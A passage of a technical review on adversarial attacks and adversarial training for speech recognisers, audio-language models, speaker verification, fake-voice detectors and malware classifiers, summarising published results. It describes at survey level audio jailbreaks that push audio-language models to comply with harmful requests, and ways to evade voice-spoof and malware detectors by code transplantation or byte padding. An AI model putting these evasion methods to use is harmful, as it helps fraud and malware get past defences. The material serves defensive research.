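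Targeted attacks on Whisper succeeded for 53% to 100% of the recordings, depending on the model, although Olivier and Raj tested only 17 recordings per model. An even fainter perturbation, at 45 dB, made Whisper misidentify the language. This raised the WER of Whisper medium above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, two languages with little training data.

Olivier and Raj suggested adversarial training as a next step, but at Whisper's scale it would take a lot of computation. Their attack on Whisper medium took about 0.6 seconds per step on one A100 graphics card. The training data is roughly 82 million half-minute clips, so a single pass with a seven-step attack would take one card about eleven years. Attacking many clips at once would be faster, and fine-tuning on a smaller collection avoids most of the computation.

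Some defences need less computation than adversarial training because they only change the input. Randomised smoothing, which adds random noise before recognition, lowered the WER of Whisper base under attack at 40 dB from 80.4% to 21.4%, but raised it on clean speech from 3.4% to 9.6%. Prescott and colleagues passed the sound through neural codecs, networks that compress speech into a short code and rebuild it. When the attack could change each audio sample by at most 0.001 and ignored the codec, the best codec setting cut Whisper's WER from 38.5% to 8.9%. The advantage of intermediate compression largely disappeared when the attack used a smooth approximation of the compression step. A standard adaptive attack, which treats the codec as if it left the sound unchanged, had made the defence look stronger than it was.

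### Adversarially trained Whisper and the feature-vocoder attack

Liao, Zhang and colleagues tested Whisper-small models trained with four variants of adversarial training in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (June 2026). The variants differ in their loss or in how they construct and weight the adversarial examples, but all guard against changes to the waveform. The variants raised the WER on clean English speech by only about one point.

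Liao and colleagues also designed an attack that slightly alters a recording's features in WavLM, a network that has learned general patterns of speech, and then turns them back into sound with a vocoder. The vocoder rebuilds every sample, so the new waveform needn't stay within any per-sample budget. Ten volunteers judged 86% of the pairs of clean and attacked recordings to be indistinguishable, and their transcripts of the attacked speech had a WER of just 5.5%.

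The attacker had no access to the defended models. Liao and colleagues computed every attack on the ordinary Whisper-small and then played the results to the others:

| Attack | WER, ordinary Whisper-small | WER, four adversarially trained versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 5.7–5.9% |
| PGD | 61.1% | 8.1–9.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 77.7% | 16.2–17.0% |
| VMI-FGSM | 78.8% | 30.3–39.1% |
| Prefix that silences Whisper | 99.5% | 5.9–6.1% |
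| Feature-vocoder attack | 75.4% | 67.2–71.3% |

MI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM are iterative attacks that smooth their gradients so that the perturbation works better on other models. The prefix is a short sound, added before the speech, that makes Whisper stop transcribing. Adversarial training removed almost all the effect of the prefix and of PGD, but reduced the effect of the feature-vocoder attack by only 4 to 8 points. Results on Mandarin were similar.

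The vocoder alone doesn't explain the errors. When Liao and colleagues ran the same procedure without the part that attacks the recogniser, the ordinary Whisper-small had a WER of only 6.6%. Adversarial training therefore failed against a change that people barely notice, because the training hadn't covered that kind of change. Training on small changes to pictures was similarly unreliable against patches. Liao and colleagues recommend extending adversarial training beyond changes to the waveform, but didn't try it, so nobody knows yet how much it would help.

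The low numbers for PGD also need caution because they show only that perturbations made for one model no longer fool its retrained versions. VMI-FGSM, which still changes only the waveform, raised the retrained models' WER by 25 to 33 points, compared with 2 to 4 points for PGD. An attacker with access to the retrained models' own gradients would probably do more damage. Liao and colleagues report neither such an attack nor the perturbation budget used in training, so we don't know how robust these models are within their own threat model.

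The attack also worked when the audio was played aloud. For 100 sentences from three speakers, played through a loudspeaker and recorded by smartphones, the WER was 7.5% without the attack and 78.2% with it. Qin and colleagues had failed to achieve this in 2019, but they needed the recogniser to output a particular sentence, while any wrong transcript counted as a success here.

### Speech-language models

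Adversarial training of recognisers as large as Whisper still seems rare, and much recent work on defences avoids retraining. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) studies attacks that suppress part of Whisper's output and proposes removing high frequencies from the audio. In tests by Liao and colleagues, such a filter reduced the WER under the silencing prefix from 99.5% to 7.5%, but the WER under the feature-vocoder attack was still 68.4%.

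The same preference appears in work on audio-language models, which answer speech instead of transcribing it. Attackers usually want these models to comply with harmful requests. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes defences that avoid retraining by adding noise to the sound or adjusting the model's internal values while it runs.

*SARSteer* (2025) belongs to the second group and shifts the model's activations towards refusal. Under PGD with a limit of 0.005 per sample, it lowered the success rate of harmful requests to Qwen2-Audio from 24.4% to 6.0%. But the undefended model complied with 51.6% of the same kind of request when the audio was unaltered. PGD therefore made the requests less effective, as did random noise, which lowered the rate to 27.2%. The experiment thus shows little about how well the defence would withstand a waveform attack that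 works.

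## Does adversarial training help speaker verification and fake-voice detection?

Speaker verification checks whether a speaker is who they claim to be, for instance when a caller logs in to a bank by voice. Fake-voice detection, also called anti-spoofing, separates live speech from replayed recordings and from speech generated by text-to-speech or voice-conversion programs. Adversarial training has raised accuracy under attack in both areas, but the main speaker studies measured it on an easier task than verification, and most tests of fake-voice detectors were weak or poorly described.

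A verification network f turns a recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the voice. The system stores the embedding of a recording made at enrolment, x_e. At login it computes the embedding of the new recording, x_t, and measures how closely the two point in the same direction:

$$S(x_e, x_t) = \frac{f(x_e) \cdot f(x_t)}{\|f(x_e)\|\,\|f(x_t)\|}$$

A speaker verification system accepts a caller if the similarity between their voice and the enrolled speaker's voice is above a threshold. A fake-voice detector also compares a score with a threshold, but it needs no enrolment because it checks only for signs that the speech isn't genuine.

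### The equal error rate

Both systems can accept a voice they should reject, or reject one they should accept. Raising the threshold for acceptance makes the first error rarer and the second more common. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal.

Suppose five genuine callers score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and five impostors score 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.45, the system rejects one genuine caller and accepts one impostor. Both error rates are one in five, so the EER is 20%.

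Suppose an attack adds 0.4 to every impostor's score. The error rates become equal at a threshold of 0.65, where the system rejects two genuine callers and accepts two impostors, so the EER is 40%, compared with 50% for guessing. But a bank would have set its threshold before the attack. If that threshold were 0.45, the system would accept all five impostors. The EER can therefore understate the damage to a system in use.

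### Why verification differs from its training task

Speaker verification is an open-set task, meaning the people who use the system weren't in its training data. Most verification networks nevertheless train on a closed set, learning to identify which of a fixed group of speakers is talking. Developers then use the embedding from inside the network for verification.

Adversarial training on this classification loss trains the network to classify the training speakers correctly under attack. An attacker at login instead tries to raise the similarity score between a recording and an enrolled voice. If the threshold is 0.45, raising the score from 0.3 to 0.5 is enough, regardless of how the network would classify the recording among the training speakers. Robust classification may make this harder, but measuring how much requires attacking the similarity score.

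Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) made such an attack in *Adversarial Defense for Automatic Speaker Verification by Cascaded Self-Supervised Learning Models*. They took five gradient steps on the similarity score, changing each value by at most 0.3, presumably in the acoustic features rather than the waveform. The attack raised the EER of an undefended verifier from 8.87% to 66.02%.

They put a chain of identical denoising networks in front of the verifier. They avoided adversarial training, which they thought would overfit to the attack used to make the training examples. Ten denoisers lowered the EER under attack to 22.94% but nearly doubled it on unaltered speech, to 17.32%. They also tested an attacker who trained a similar denoiser and used it to craft the attack. Against this attack, three denoisers lowered the EER only from 54.55% to 40.69%. The attack was designed for a single denoiser,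 so one designed for all three might have done more damage.

An end-to-end verifier avoids the mismatch because it learns the verification score directly. *Adversarial Regularization for End-to-End Robust Speaker Verification* (2019) applied adversarial training to such a verifier by adding two penalties to the training loss, one based on FGSM examples and one based on how much the output changes within a small region around each input. Jati, Hsu and colleagues (2020) report in *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems* that this improved verification, but that the tests used only FGSM, on features instead of audio. Single-step tests on features were also the main weakness of early work on speech recognition.

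### Naming one of 251 speakers

Jati and colleagues attacked the waveform itself, but they studied closed-set identification and left verification to later work. Their network had to identify which of 251 people, all in the training data, was speaking in a recording from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks. The attack could change each audio sample by at most 0.002, which puts the perturbation about 30 dB below the speech.

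They compared three defences. Two were adversarial training with FGSM and with ten steps of PGD, on batches of half clean and half attacked recordings. The third, adversarial Lipschitz regularisation, looks for the small change that alters the network's output the most and penalises the network if the output moves too far. CW, in the table, is an attack that looks for a small change that makes a wrong speaker score highest:

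| Training | Clean accuracy | FGSM | CW, ℓ∞ | PGD, 100 steps | CW, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94% | 25% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| FGSM examples | 82% | 20% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Lipschitz regularisation | 96% | 44% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD examples | 92% | 73% | 58% | 43% | 9% |

Only PGD training protected against a 100-step PGD attack, and it lowered clean accuracy by just two points. FGSM training lowered clean accuracy by twelve points and gave no robustness against PGD, as Mądry and colleagues had also found at larger perturbation budgets. Lipschitz regularisation appeared to help against FGSM, but it failed completely against PGD and needed 2,500 epochs of training instead of 30.

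The 43% appears fairly stable, as accuracy was about 48% after ten attack steps, 45% after twenty and 43% after a hundred. Jati and colleagues attribute the much lower 9% in the last column to training on ℓ∞ changes alone. They may be right, but the ℓ2 attack has no fixed limit on the size of its changes, so the 9% doesn't measure how large a change the defence can withstand.

Adding Gaussian noise to the training recordings, scaled to the attack's budget, was not an effective substitute for adversarial training. Accuracy stayed at zero under PGD and fell from 25% to 17% under FGSM. An attacker also doesn't need access to the exact network, since adversarial examples computed on a larger network of a different design reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 8%.

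### Combining several attack losses

Several of the same researchers then tried to improve the inner attack. Pal, Jati and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Defense for Deep Speaker Recognition Using Hybrid Adversarial Training*, argued that a network becomes more robust if its training examples expose different weaknesses. Their attack maximises three losses at once, with equal weights:

$$L_{adv} = L_{CE} + L_{FS} + L_{M}$$

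- L_CE is the usual cross-entropy loss, which makes the true speaker less probable.
- L_FS, the feature-scattering loss, compares a whole batch of clean recordings with its altered version and pushes the network's outputs for the two apart. It ignores the speakers' names. An attack that uses the names can leave a pattern in the perturbation that gives the speaker away, and the network may learn to read that pattern instead of the voice.
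- L_M, the margin loss, raises the score of the strongest wrong speaker relative to that of the true one.

The attack takes ten steps, and the network trains on the clean and altered recordings together. Pal and colleagues used the same recordings and budget as the earlier study:

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD, 40 steps | CW, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
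| FGSM | 97.6% | 57.0% | 9.6% | 12.4% |
| Feature scattering alone | 96.1% | 82.9% | 53.2% | 32.5% |
| PGD | 97.3% | 88.8% | 75.6% | 75.3% |
| Hybrid | 97.7% | 90.1% | 78.8% | 78.5% |

Training on the hybrid attack did about three points better than training on PGD and lost slightly less clean accuracy. Training on feature scattering alone gave 96.5% accuracy under 40 steps of the same attack but only 32.5% under CW, so testing only with the training attack would have greatly overstated the model's robustness.

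Under ten steps of PGD, Jati and colleagues' PGD-trained network was about 48% accurate, while Pal and colleagues' was 78.2% accurate. Pal and colleagues trained for 200 epochs instead of 30, with a different optimiser and a falling learning rate. If these settings explain the gap, they affected accuracy about ten times as much as the hybrid loss did. The object detector MTD was similarly sensitive to details of its training.

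Pal and colleagues also checked for gradient masking. Accuracy was nearly the same after 10 and 100 steps of PGD, fell towards zero at large budgets, and stayed near 97% when the attack was generated on another network. These are good signs, especially since training on half-clean batches had failed in segmentation. But the checks didn't include a random search like AutoAttack's, and the test attacks used the three losses separately, never combined as they were in training.

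Jati and colleagues wrote that using more than ten attack steps in training was too computationally demanding for them, even though their network had only 219,000 parameters. The larger network they used to test transferred attacks had 4.4 million.

### Fake-voice detectors under attack

Most work on fake-voice detection uses recordings from ASVspoof, a series of public challenges. The "logical access" part of the 2019 edition contains genuine speech and speech produced by many text-to-speech and voice-conversion programs, but no replayed recordings.

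In *Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of Automatic Speaker Verification*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2019) attacked three detectors modelled on strong entries in that challenge. They altered the spectrum, which records the energy at each frequency over time, and then turned it back into sound. Their budgets limit how much each value of the spectrum can change on a logarithmic scale, so they aren't comparable with a waveform budget.

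| EER | Unattacked | PGD, budget 0.1 | PGD, budget 1 | FGSM, budget 5 | PGD, budget 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCNN, large | 3.9% | 6.3% | 54.4% | 48.5% | 93.1% |
| LCNN, small | 6.2% | 17.4% | 73.6% | 48.4% | 89.8% |
| SENet | 6.1% | 13.9% | 62.7% | 51.6% | 87.2% |

At the largest budget, PGD almost reversed the detectors' ranking of genuine and fake speech, while FGSM only reduced their performance to chance. Five listeners heard 50 pairs of original and attacked recordings and tried to match each pair to a reference. They were right 48.4% of the time, close to chance.

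Some of the same researchers tested defences soon afterwards. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of ASV*, first trained two detectors normally and then continued with examples from a ten-step PGD attack at a budget of 5. They also tried smoothing the spectrum with a filter that replaces each value with the mean or median of its neighbours:

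| Accuracy | SENet | VGG |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training, clean | 99.97% | 99.99% |
| Normal training, attacked | 48.32% | 37.06% |
| Normal training, attacked, mean filter | 82.39% | 93.95% |
| Adversarial training, clean | 99.75% | 99.99% |
| Adversarial training, attacked | 92.40% | 98.60% |
| Adversarial training, attacked, mean filter | 93.76% | 99.24% |

Adversarial training seems to restore nearly all the lost accuracy at almost no cost. There are several reasons for doubt:

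- The attack was weak. A detector has only two possible answers, so a good attack should bring an undefended one close to 0% accuracy, not 37% or 48%. At the same budget, Liu and colleagues had pushed similar detectors to EERs of about 90%, using random restarts.
- As in the study that adapted SAM, Wu and colleagues don't state whether they computed new adversarial examples for the retrained detectors.
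- The test speech came from the same programs as the training speech, so the task was easier than detecting fakes from unfamiliar ones.

The filter results apply only to an attacker who doesn't know about the filter. Vocoders and codecs used to defend speech recognisers lost much of their apparent benefit once attackers took them into account.

### Twelve detectors, eight attacks

*Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (Uddin, Farooq and Malik, 2025) tested twelve detectors against eight attacks on five collections of fake speech. Six detectors worked on raw audio and six on spectrograms, which show a sound's frequencies over time. Four of the attacks used gradients: FGSM, PGD, CW and DeepFool, which looks for the nearest point where the detector's answer changes. The other four changed the pitch, smoothed the waveform, added noise or stored the sound at lower precision.

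They then adversarially trained four of the best detectors on examples of these attacks with randomly chosen settings. Afterwards, the average EER under attack was 28% for the raw-audio detectors and 18% for the spectrogram detectors. This was still worse than the same four detectors' unattacked averages before adversarial training, which were about 24% and 17%. The overall unattacked averages of 30% and 19% are higher because they include the eight weaker detectors.

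The next table compares each detector with its own earlier scores. The second column averages the published EERs for the eight attacks. The last two compare the unattacked detector with the adversarially trained one on one collection that was used in training and one that wasn't:

| Detector | Unattacked | Eight attacks, normal training | After adversarial training | CodecFake (in training) | WaveFake (not in training) |
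|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw audio, first | 21% | 35% | 22% | 25% → 10% | 10% → 19% |
| Raw audio, second | 27% | 42% | 34% | 23% → 31% | 38% → 44% |
| FFD, spectrogram | 16% | 62% | 17% | 6% → 1% | 4% → 25% |
| CORE, spectrogram | 18% | 54% | 19% | 7% → 1% | 8% → 30% |

On average, adversarial training undid most of the damage for three of the four detectors. For the spectrogram detectors, this is partly because the average includes collections they had trained on, where they did better under attack than they had on unaltered recordings. On WaveFake, however, their EERs rose to several times the unattacked values. These detectors may have learned to recognise fakes from familiar programs even under attack, without becoming robust on fakes from other programs.

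Uddin and colleagues don't give separate results for each attack after retraining. This is a serious gap because the attacks differ greatly in strength. Before retraining, smoothing improved the first raw-audio detector, lowering its EER from 21% to 12%, while PGD raised it to 68%. An average over both attacks can look good even if PGD still works. It is also unclear from the description whether the attacks were rebuilt for the retrained detectors.

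Uddin, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELD*, trained generator networks to rewrite fake recordings so that detectors take them for real speech. This lowered the detectors' average accuracy on ASVspoof 2019 from 95.5% to 59.8%. They note that earlier adversarial training for these detectors had covered only small perturbations. Their defence passes every recording through another generator and trains a classifier on the input and output together to separate real recordings from attacked fakes. They report accuracy above 98%.

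### Retraining on everyday changes

An attacker without gradients, or even without access to the detector, can still fool it by editing the sound. *DeePen* (Müller, Kawa and colleagues, 2025) applied 17 common modifications, such as echo, background music and MP3 compression, with random settings, and fooled both open-source and commercial detectors. Changing the playing speed by up to 20% lowered one commercial system's accuracy on genuine speech from 100% to 14%. Removing low frequencies made fakes pass as genuine, lowering the same system's accuracy on a newer collection of fakes from 94% to 13%.

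Unlike gradient attacks, these modifications are often audible and can change almost every audio sample by a large amount, so they fall outside the perturbation budgets used in adversarial training. They are also chosen without regard to the detector's weaknesses. Retraining on them is ordinary data augmentation because it doesn't search for the most harmful version of each recording.

Müller and colleagues retrained a detector built on the pre-trained speech network wav2vec 2.0. The table gives its accuracy on ASVspoof 2019, where half of the test recordings were fake:

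| Modification | Normal training | Retrained on all 17 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 99.1% |
| Background music | 84.1% | 93.3% |
| Echo | 59.9% | 93.6% |
| Low frequencies removed | 50.8% | 85.7% |
| Speed | 51.5% | 84.5% |
| Pitch | 55.0% | 80.2% |
| Average, including unaltered speech | 82.0% | 94.9% |

The detector lost almost no accuracy on unaltered speech, but it still misjudged about one in five recordings with a changed pitch. Retraining on some modifications also helped against others. Retraining on speed changes alone raised accuracy on pitch changes by 24 points, and retraining on nine of the 17 modifications worked almost as well as retraining on all of them. However, those nine did not include the removal of high frequencies, and retraining on them gave no improvement against it.

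Müller and colleagues call this an adaptive defence because the defender knows the modifications, but the attacker doesn't adapt and keeps drawing from the same list. *Proteus* (Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed, 2026) automated the attacker's side. The work was done at Resemble AI, which sells a fake-voice detector and tested its own product. The program applies two or three modifications in a row, reads the detector's score and builds on the combinations that shift it most. It discards any result that changes too many words in an automatic transcript or alters the speaker's voice too much.

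Of 17,405 combinations, 4,847 passed these checks. Artificial reverberation followed by a common audio codec moved the score of one genuine recording by 0.99 on a scale from 0 (genuine) to 1 (fake). The size of the shift depends on which steps are combined and in what order. In one chain, automatic volume control shifted the score by only 0.13, but MP3 compression after it added 0.51. All of the 100 most effective combinations made genuine speech look fake, which could help someone discredit an authentic recording. The search covered only four genuine and four fake recordings, too few to establish how often this happens.

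Resemble AI adds the most harmful combinations to the detector's training data, retrains it and runs the search again. This is closer to adversarial training than DeePen's random modifications are, because each search targets the current detector. But the search runs between training rounds instead of at every update, and it chooses only from a fixed set of about 110 settings. Müller and colleagues don't report the detector's scores after retraining, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

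## Which changes can an attacker make to a program without breaking it?

A malware classifier, or detector, labels a program as malicious or benign. An attacker who alters malware mainly needs the program to keep running and doing its damage, whereas one who alters a picture or a recording usually wants people not to notice the change.

### What malware classifiers read

*A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers* (Park and Yener, 2020) describes three kinds of classifier input. Static features come from inspecting the program without running it, and include its instructions, the operating-system functions it calls (API calls) and any network addresses written into it. Dynamic features come from running the program in a sandbox, an isolated test environment that records which files it edits, which processes it starts and what it sends over the network. Some neural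 networks instead take the file's raw bytes as input, without hand-designed features. The best known of these, MalConv, reads from the start of the file up to a fixed length.

DREBIN, a much-studied classifier for Android apps, uses static features. Its dataset has 545,333 of them, each recording whether an app contains a particular item, such as a permission, a screen, an API call or a network address. Each app is therefore represented as a list of zeros and ones, almost all of them zeros, and the average malicious app has 62 ones.

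A byte, like a pixel value, is a number from 0 to 255. Raising a pixel from 100 to 101 makes it slightly brighter. The same change to a byte of program code may produce a different instruction or pass the wrong value to a function, and the program may crash. Yet an attacker can add thousands of bytes to the end of a file without affecting what the program does, because the program never uses them. Limiting the size of the change, as is usual for images, is therefore a poor way to ensure that a program still works.

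### Pierazzi's four constraints

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, separate the problem space, which contains real programs, from the feature space, which contains the numbers a classifier computes from them. A function φ turns a program z into its features φ(z). The attacker looks for a sequence of changes T that solves

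$$\min_{T \in \mathcal{T}} f\big(\varphi(T(z))\big)$$

where f is the malicious score minus the benign score. The attack succeeds if f falls below zero and the altered program meets four constraints:

- **Available transformations**, written 𝒯, are the changes the attacker can make automatically. Ready-made tools can add a section to a Windows program, but removing an imported function requires the source code, which someone who bought the malware may not have, as *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) points out.
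- **Preserved semantics** means that the program still behaves as before. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike, so Pierazzi and colleagues define this as passing a chosen set of tests.
- **Plausibility** means that the program looks genuine to an analyst who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing** means that the change survives automatic cleaning, such as the removal of code that never runs. Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025), in the extended version of the paper, replace this with "absent artifacts".

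With images, a small pixel budget preserves both meaning and plausibility because the picture still looks the same. Malware has no equally simple constraint that preserves both, and sometimes an attack is impossible. *Phantomware* (2026) formally describes this case, in which a detector recognises every working variant of a program as malware, so no search method can find one that evades it.

### Why a feature vector is not a program

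PGD works on images because the gradient shows how to change each pixel. DREBIN's feature map φ only records which items an app contains, so it provides no gradient with respect to the code. An attacker can't simply invert φ either, because many programs can share one feature vector and some vectors match no working program. Pierazzi and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. Attacks on the frequency features of speech had a milder version of the same problem.

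The attacker therefore has to change the real program and see which features result. Often there are more than intended. Suppose a simple classifier adds up the weights of the features present and calls an app malicious if the total is above zero. An attacker wants to add the address of an advertising server, which is common in benign apps. The address comes in a code fragment borrowed from such an app, and the fragment also needs a banner screen, internet access and a call that reads the phone's ID. The weights are invented:

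| Feature | Weight | Original malware | Address alone | Whole fragment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to send texts | +0.7 | yes | yes | yes |
| Internet permission | +0.1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Advertising server's address | −0.9 | no | yes | yes |
| Banner screen | −0.3 | no | no | yes |
| Call that reads the phone's ID | +0.6 | no | no | yes |
| **Score** | | **0.8** | **−0.1** | **0.2** |

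On paper, switching on one feature is enough. In the real app, the fragment switches on three, and the score stays above zero. The banner screen and the ID call are side-effect features, which Pierazzi and colleagues write as η:

$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta$$

Here x is the original feature vector and δ is the intended change. Side effects depend on the host app and can help or hurt the attacker. If the malware already read the phone's ID, its score would start at 1.4, and the same fragment would lower it by 1.2 instead of 0.6.

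### Adding features only

Adding to a program is usually the safest change. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) notes that the attacks it covers assume an attacker can only add features. According to *Tarallo* (2025), an attacker trying to evade a detector that reads a program's sequence of API calls can insert calls, but deleting or altering existing ones would damage the program.

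In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016), Grosse, Papernot and colleagues attacked neural networks they had trained on DREBIN's features. They allowed at most 20 additions, all in the app's manifest, a file that lists its components and the permissions it requests. At each step, the attack computes the gradient and switches on the absent feature that most raises the benign score. It stops when the network classifies the app as benign or the limit is reached, so it takes very little computation, at most 20 gradients per app.

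The attack let 35% to 84% of previously detected malware evade detection, depending on the network. For the main design, with two layers of 200 neurons, the share was about 63% to 69% in most training setups. Restricting a network to manifest features raised the share to as much as 99%, probably because the attacker could then add any feature the network used.

Grosse and colleagues' algorithm outputs a feature vector rather than an app. They reason that adding each feature to an app takes only one extra line in the manifest, which wouldn't interfere with the app's functions. Pierazzi and colleagues object that a defender could easily find and remove permissions the code never uses, or entries for components that don't exist.

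A monotonic classifier, in which added features can only raise the malicious score, would stop add-only attacks on malware entirely. But Pierazzi and colleagues report that for Windows programs this approach caused many false alarms and lowered the detection rate by 13% on average. An attacker might also start with a benign app and add a small piece of malicious code to it.

### Filling unused bytes

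An attacker targeting a classifier that reads raw bytes can append bytes to the file or write them into gaps that the compiler left between the file's sections. *A Comparison of State-of-the-Art Techniques for Generating Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2021) also describes attacks that change or extend the header at the start of a Windows program. The attacker uses gradients to help choose the byte values, but a byte must be a whole number, so the attack has to convert the gradient's direction into an allowed value.

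In *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018), appending bytes to malware files let at most 60% of them evade MalConv. This method fails when a file is already longer than MalConv's fixed input, because the network never reads the appended bytes. A defender can also strip unused bytes before classification.

Demetrio and Coull (2020) note in *Adversarial EXEmples* that an attack can be less effective if it changes only areas the program doesn't use. An attacker can instead try riskier changes and run every variant in a sandbox to discard the broken ones, but this takes a lot of computation. They propose changes based on the Windows file format that should preserve the program's function without sandbox testing.

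### Rewriting and moving code

Other attacks alter the code that runs. *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (Salman, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) studies an attack by Lucas and colleagues that combines two methods. The first replaces instructions with equivalent ones, such as subtracting −16 instead of adding 16, or reorders instructions that don't depend on each other. The second moves blocks of code to a new section, leaves a jump to the new location and fills the gap with instructions that have no effect.

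The gradient can't dictate these changes as it does in PGD. The attack instead proposes a valid rewrite and keeps it only if

$$\langle g,\; x' - x\rangle > 0$$

where x and x′ are the network's internal representations of the program before and after the rewrite, and g is the gradient of the loss. A positive value means that the rewrite moves the program in a direction that should raise the loss. An attacker without gradients has to run the detector on each candidate. For a filler byte that can take any value, that means 256 runs where the attack with gradients needs none.

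An attacker can safely rewrite only the code they can analyse with confidence, which limits the number of possible changes. Moving code also makes the file larger, so the attacker limits the growth, for example to 1% of the original size. Large changes can also reveal the technique, as Salman and colleagues found when they trained a model to tell rewritten programs from originals.

They also found that programs rewritten to fool one detector usually failed to fool others. They tested MalConv, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) with hand-designed features, and a fuzzy hash, which recognises files that share large parts with known malware. A majority vote of the three blocked much of the attack. Each attack targeted only one detector, so the result doesn't show how well the vote would work against an attacker who targeted all three at once.

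### Transplanting benign code into Android apps

Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack that copies working code from benign apps into malware. Each fragment comes with the code it depends on, which makes it look genuine. The attack inserts the fragment where it never runs, so the malware's behaviour should stay the same. The researchers first put each fragment into an almost empty app to estimate its side effects. The attack then chooses the fragments that lower the malicious score most, skipping any that would add a dangerous permission or more than one new permission.

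They tested it on about 170,000 apps with two classifiers, DREBIN and Sec-SVM, and the attacker knew both completely. Sec-SVM is a hardened version of DREBIN that limits the size of every weight so that no single feature can decide the result. If no weight in the example could exceed 0.3 in size, the attacker would need two benign features instead of one.

| | DREBIN | Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Test malware caught before the attack | 5,330 of 5,952 | 4,108 of 5,952 |
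| Transplants without tool errors, attack just crosses the threshold | 89.5% | 80.4% |
| Transplants without tool errors, attack goes well past the threshold | 85.0% | 73.3% |
| Error-free apps that evaded the classifier | 100% | 100% |

The attack took less than two minutes per app on average, even against Sec-SVM, and never more than about 33 minutes. Nearly all of that time was spent editing the code rather than choosing the fragments. The 100% success rate leaves out the apps on which the editing tool failed. If those apps are counted as failures, the attack on Sec-SVM succeeded for 73% to 80% of the malware. Even without an attack, Sec-SVM missed 31% of the malware, compared with 10% for DREBIN.

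Pierazzi and colleagues installed and started the altered apps on an emulator but didn't compare their full behaviour, so the share that still worked as malware may be lower than the share that started. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) argues that checks of this kind overstate success, since malicious code often runs in the background and can fail without the app crashing. It also criticises transplantation for bringing in many unwanted features and often producing apps that don't build. *DroidBreaker* presents a rival attack, but the transplant failures that Pierazzi and colleagues report support part of its criticism.

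### What this means for tests on feature vectors

Sec-SVM's original evaluation measured robustness by how many features an attacker had to change. Evading Sec-SVM takes more than 50 changes on average, so the defence works by that measure. But one transplanted code fragment can add many features at once, so requiring more changes adds little to the attacker's work. A test that allowed only 20 additions, the limit Grosse and colleagues used, would probably have made Sec-SVM look much safer than it was.

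Tests on feature vectors can still be useful. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a program can evade a classifier only if a feature vector within the limits that apply to real programs also evades it. A classifier that resisted every such vector would therefore resist every working program. The proof applies only if the test's limits cover every change an attacker can make to a real program, and a cap on the number of changed features doesn't ensure that.

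Testing or training on real altered programs avoids this problem but takes far longer. Pierazzi and colleagues' training set contains about 11,700 malicious apps. At 100 seconds per app, altering each app once would take about two weeks on a machine that handled one at a time. Adversarial training would have to repeat this work as the classifier changed.

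## How are malware classifiers adversarially trained, and which attacks do they then resist?

A malware classifier can train on altered feature vectors or on altered programs. Training on feature vectors takes much less computation, so researchers started there, but a stronger attack has since broken the best-known defences of this kind. Training on real Windows programs has given more convincing robustness, mostly against the kinds of changes used in training.

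### Counting false alarms

A detector gives each file a score and flags the file if the score is above a threshold. Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector's usefulness because benign files vastly outnumber malicious ones on most computers. *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (Lucas, Pai and colleagues, 2023) used a version of MalConv, the network that reads raw bytes, that correctly classified 98.5% of its test files. If it made mistakes equally often on benign and malicious files, it would raise about 15,000 false alarms per million benign files.

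The standard measure is therefore the true positive rate (TPR) at a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%. The evaluator sets the threshold so that the detector flags one benign file in a thousand, then measures the share of malware it catches. At this threshold, MalConv caught 96.1% of the malware.

A fixed false positive rate also makes robustness scores more meaningful. A detector that flags every file resists every attack but is useless. Adversarial training can push a detector toward flagging too many files by teaching it to treat benign-looking features as suspicious. With the false positive rate held at 0.1%, such a detector needs a higher threshold, so it misses more malware.

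### Training on feature vectors

Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, adapted the min-max objective to Windows programs described by zeros and ones. Each of the 22,761 features records whether a program contains a particular call to Windows. The attacker may add calls but not remove any, so the allowed versions of a program x are

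$$S(x) = \{\bar{x} \in \{0,1\}^m : \bar{x}_j \ge x_j \text{ for every } j\}$$

A program that lacks n of the features has 2^n allowed versions, far too many to try. PGD can't search them directly either, because it produces fractions and a program can't contain 0.7 of a call. Al-Dujaili and colleagues tried four inner attacks, each with 50 steps:

- dFGSM lets every feature take values between 0 and 1, moves each by 0.02 per step, and finally rounds at a fixed threshold.
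- rFGSM takes the same steps but rounds at random, so a value of 0.7 becomes 1 with a probability of 70%.
- BGA adds, at each step, every feature whose gradient is at least the root mean square of all the gradients.
- BCA adds only the feature with the largest gradient at each step.

During training, the attack alters only the malware, because makers of benign programs have no reason to want them flagged. The table gives the share of malware that evaded each network. The last column shows results for the attack by Grosse and colleagues, which adds whichever feature most raises the benign score.

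| Training attack | No attack | dFGSM | rFGSM | BGA | BCA | Grosse |
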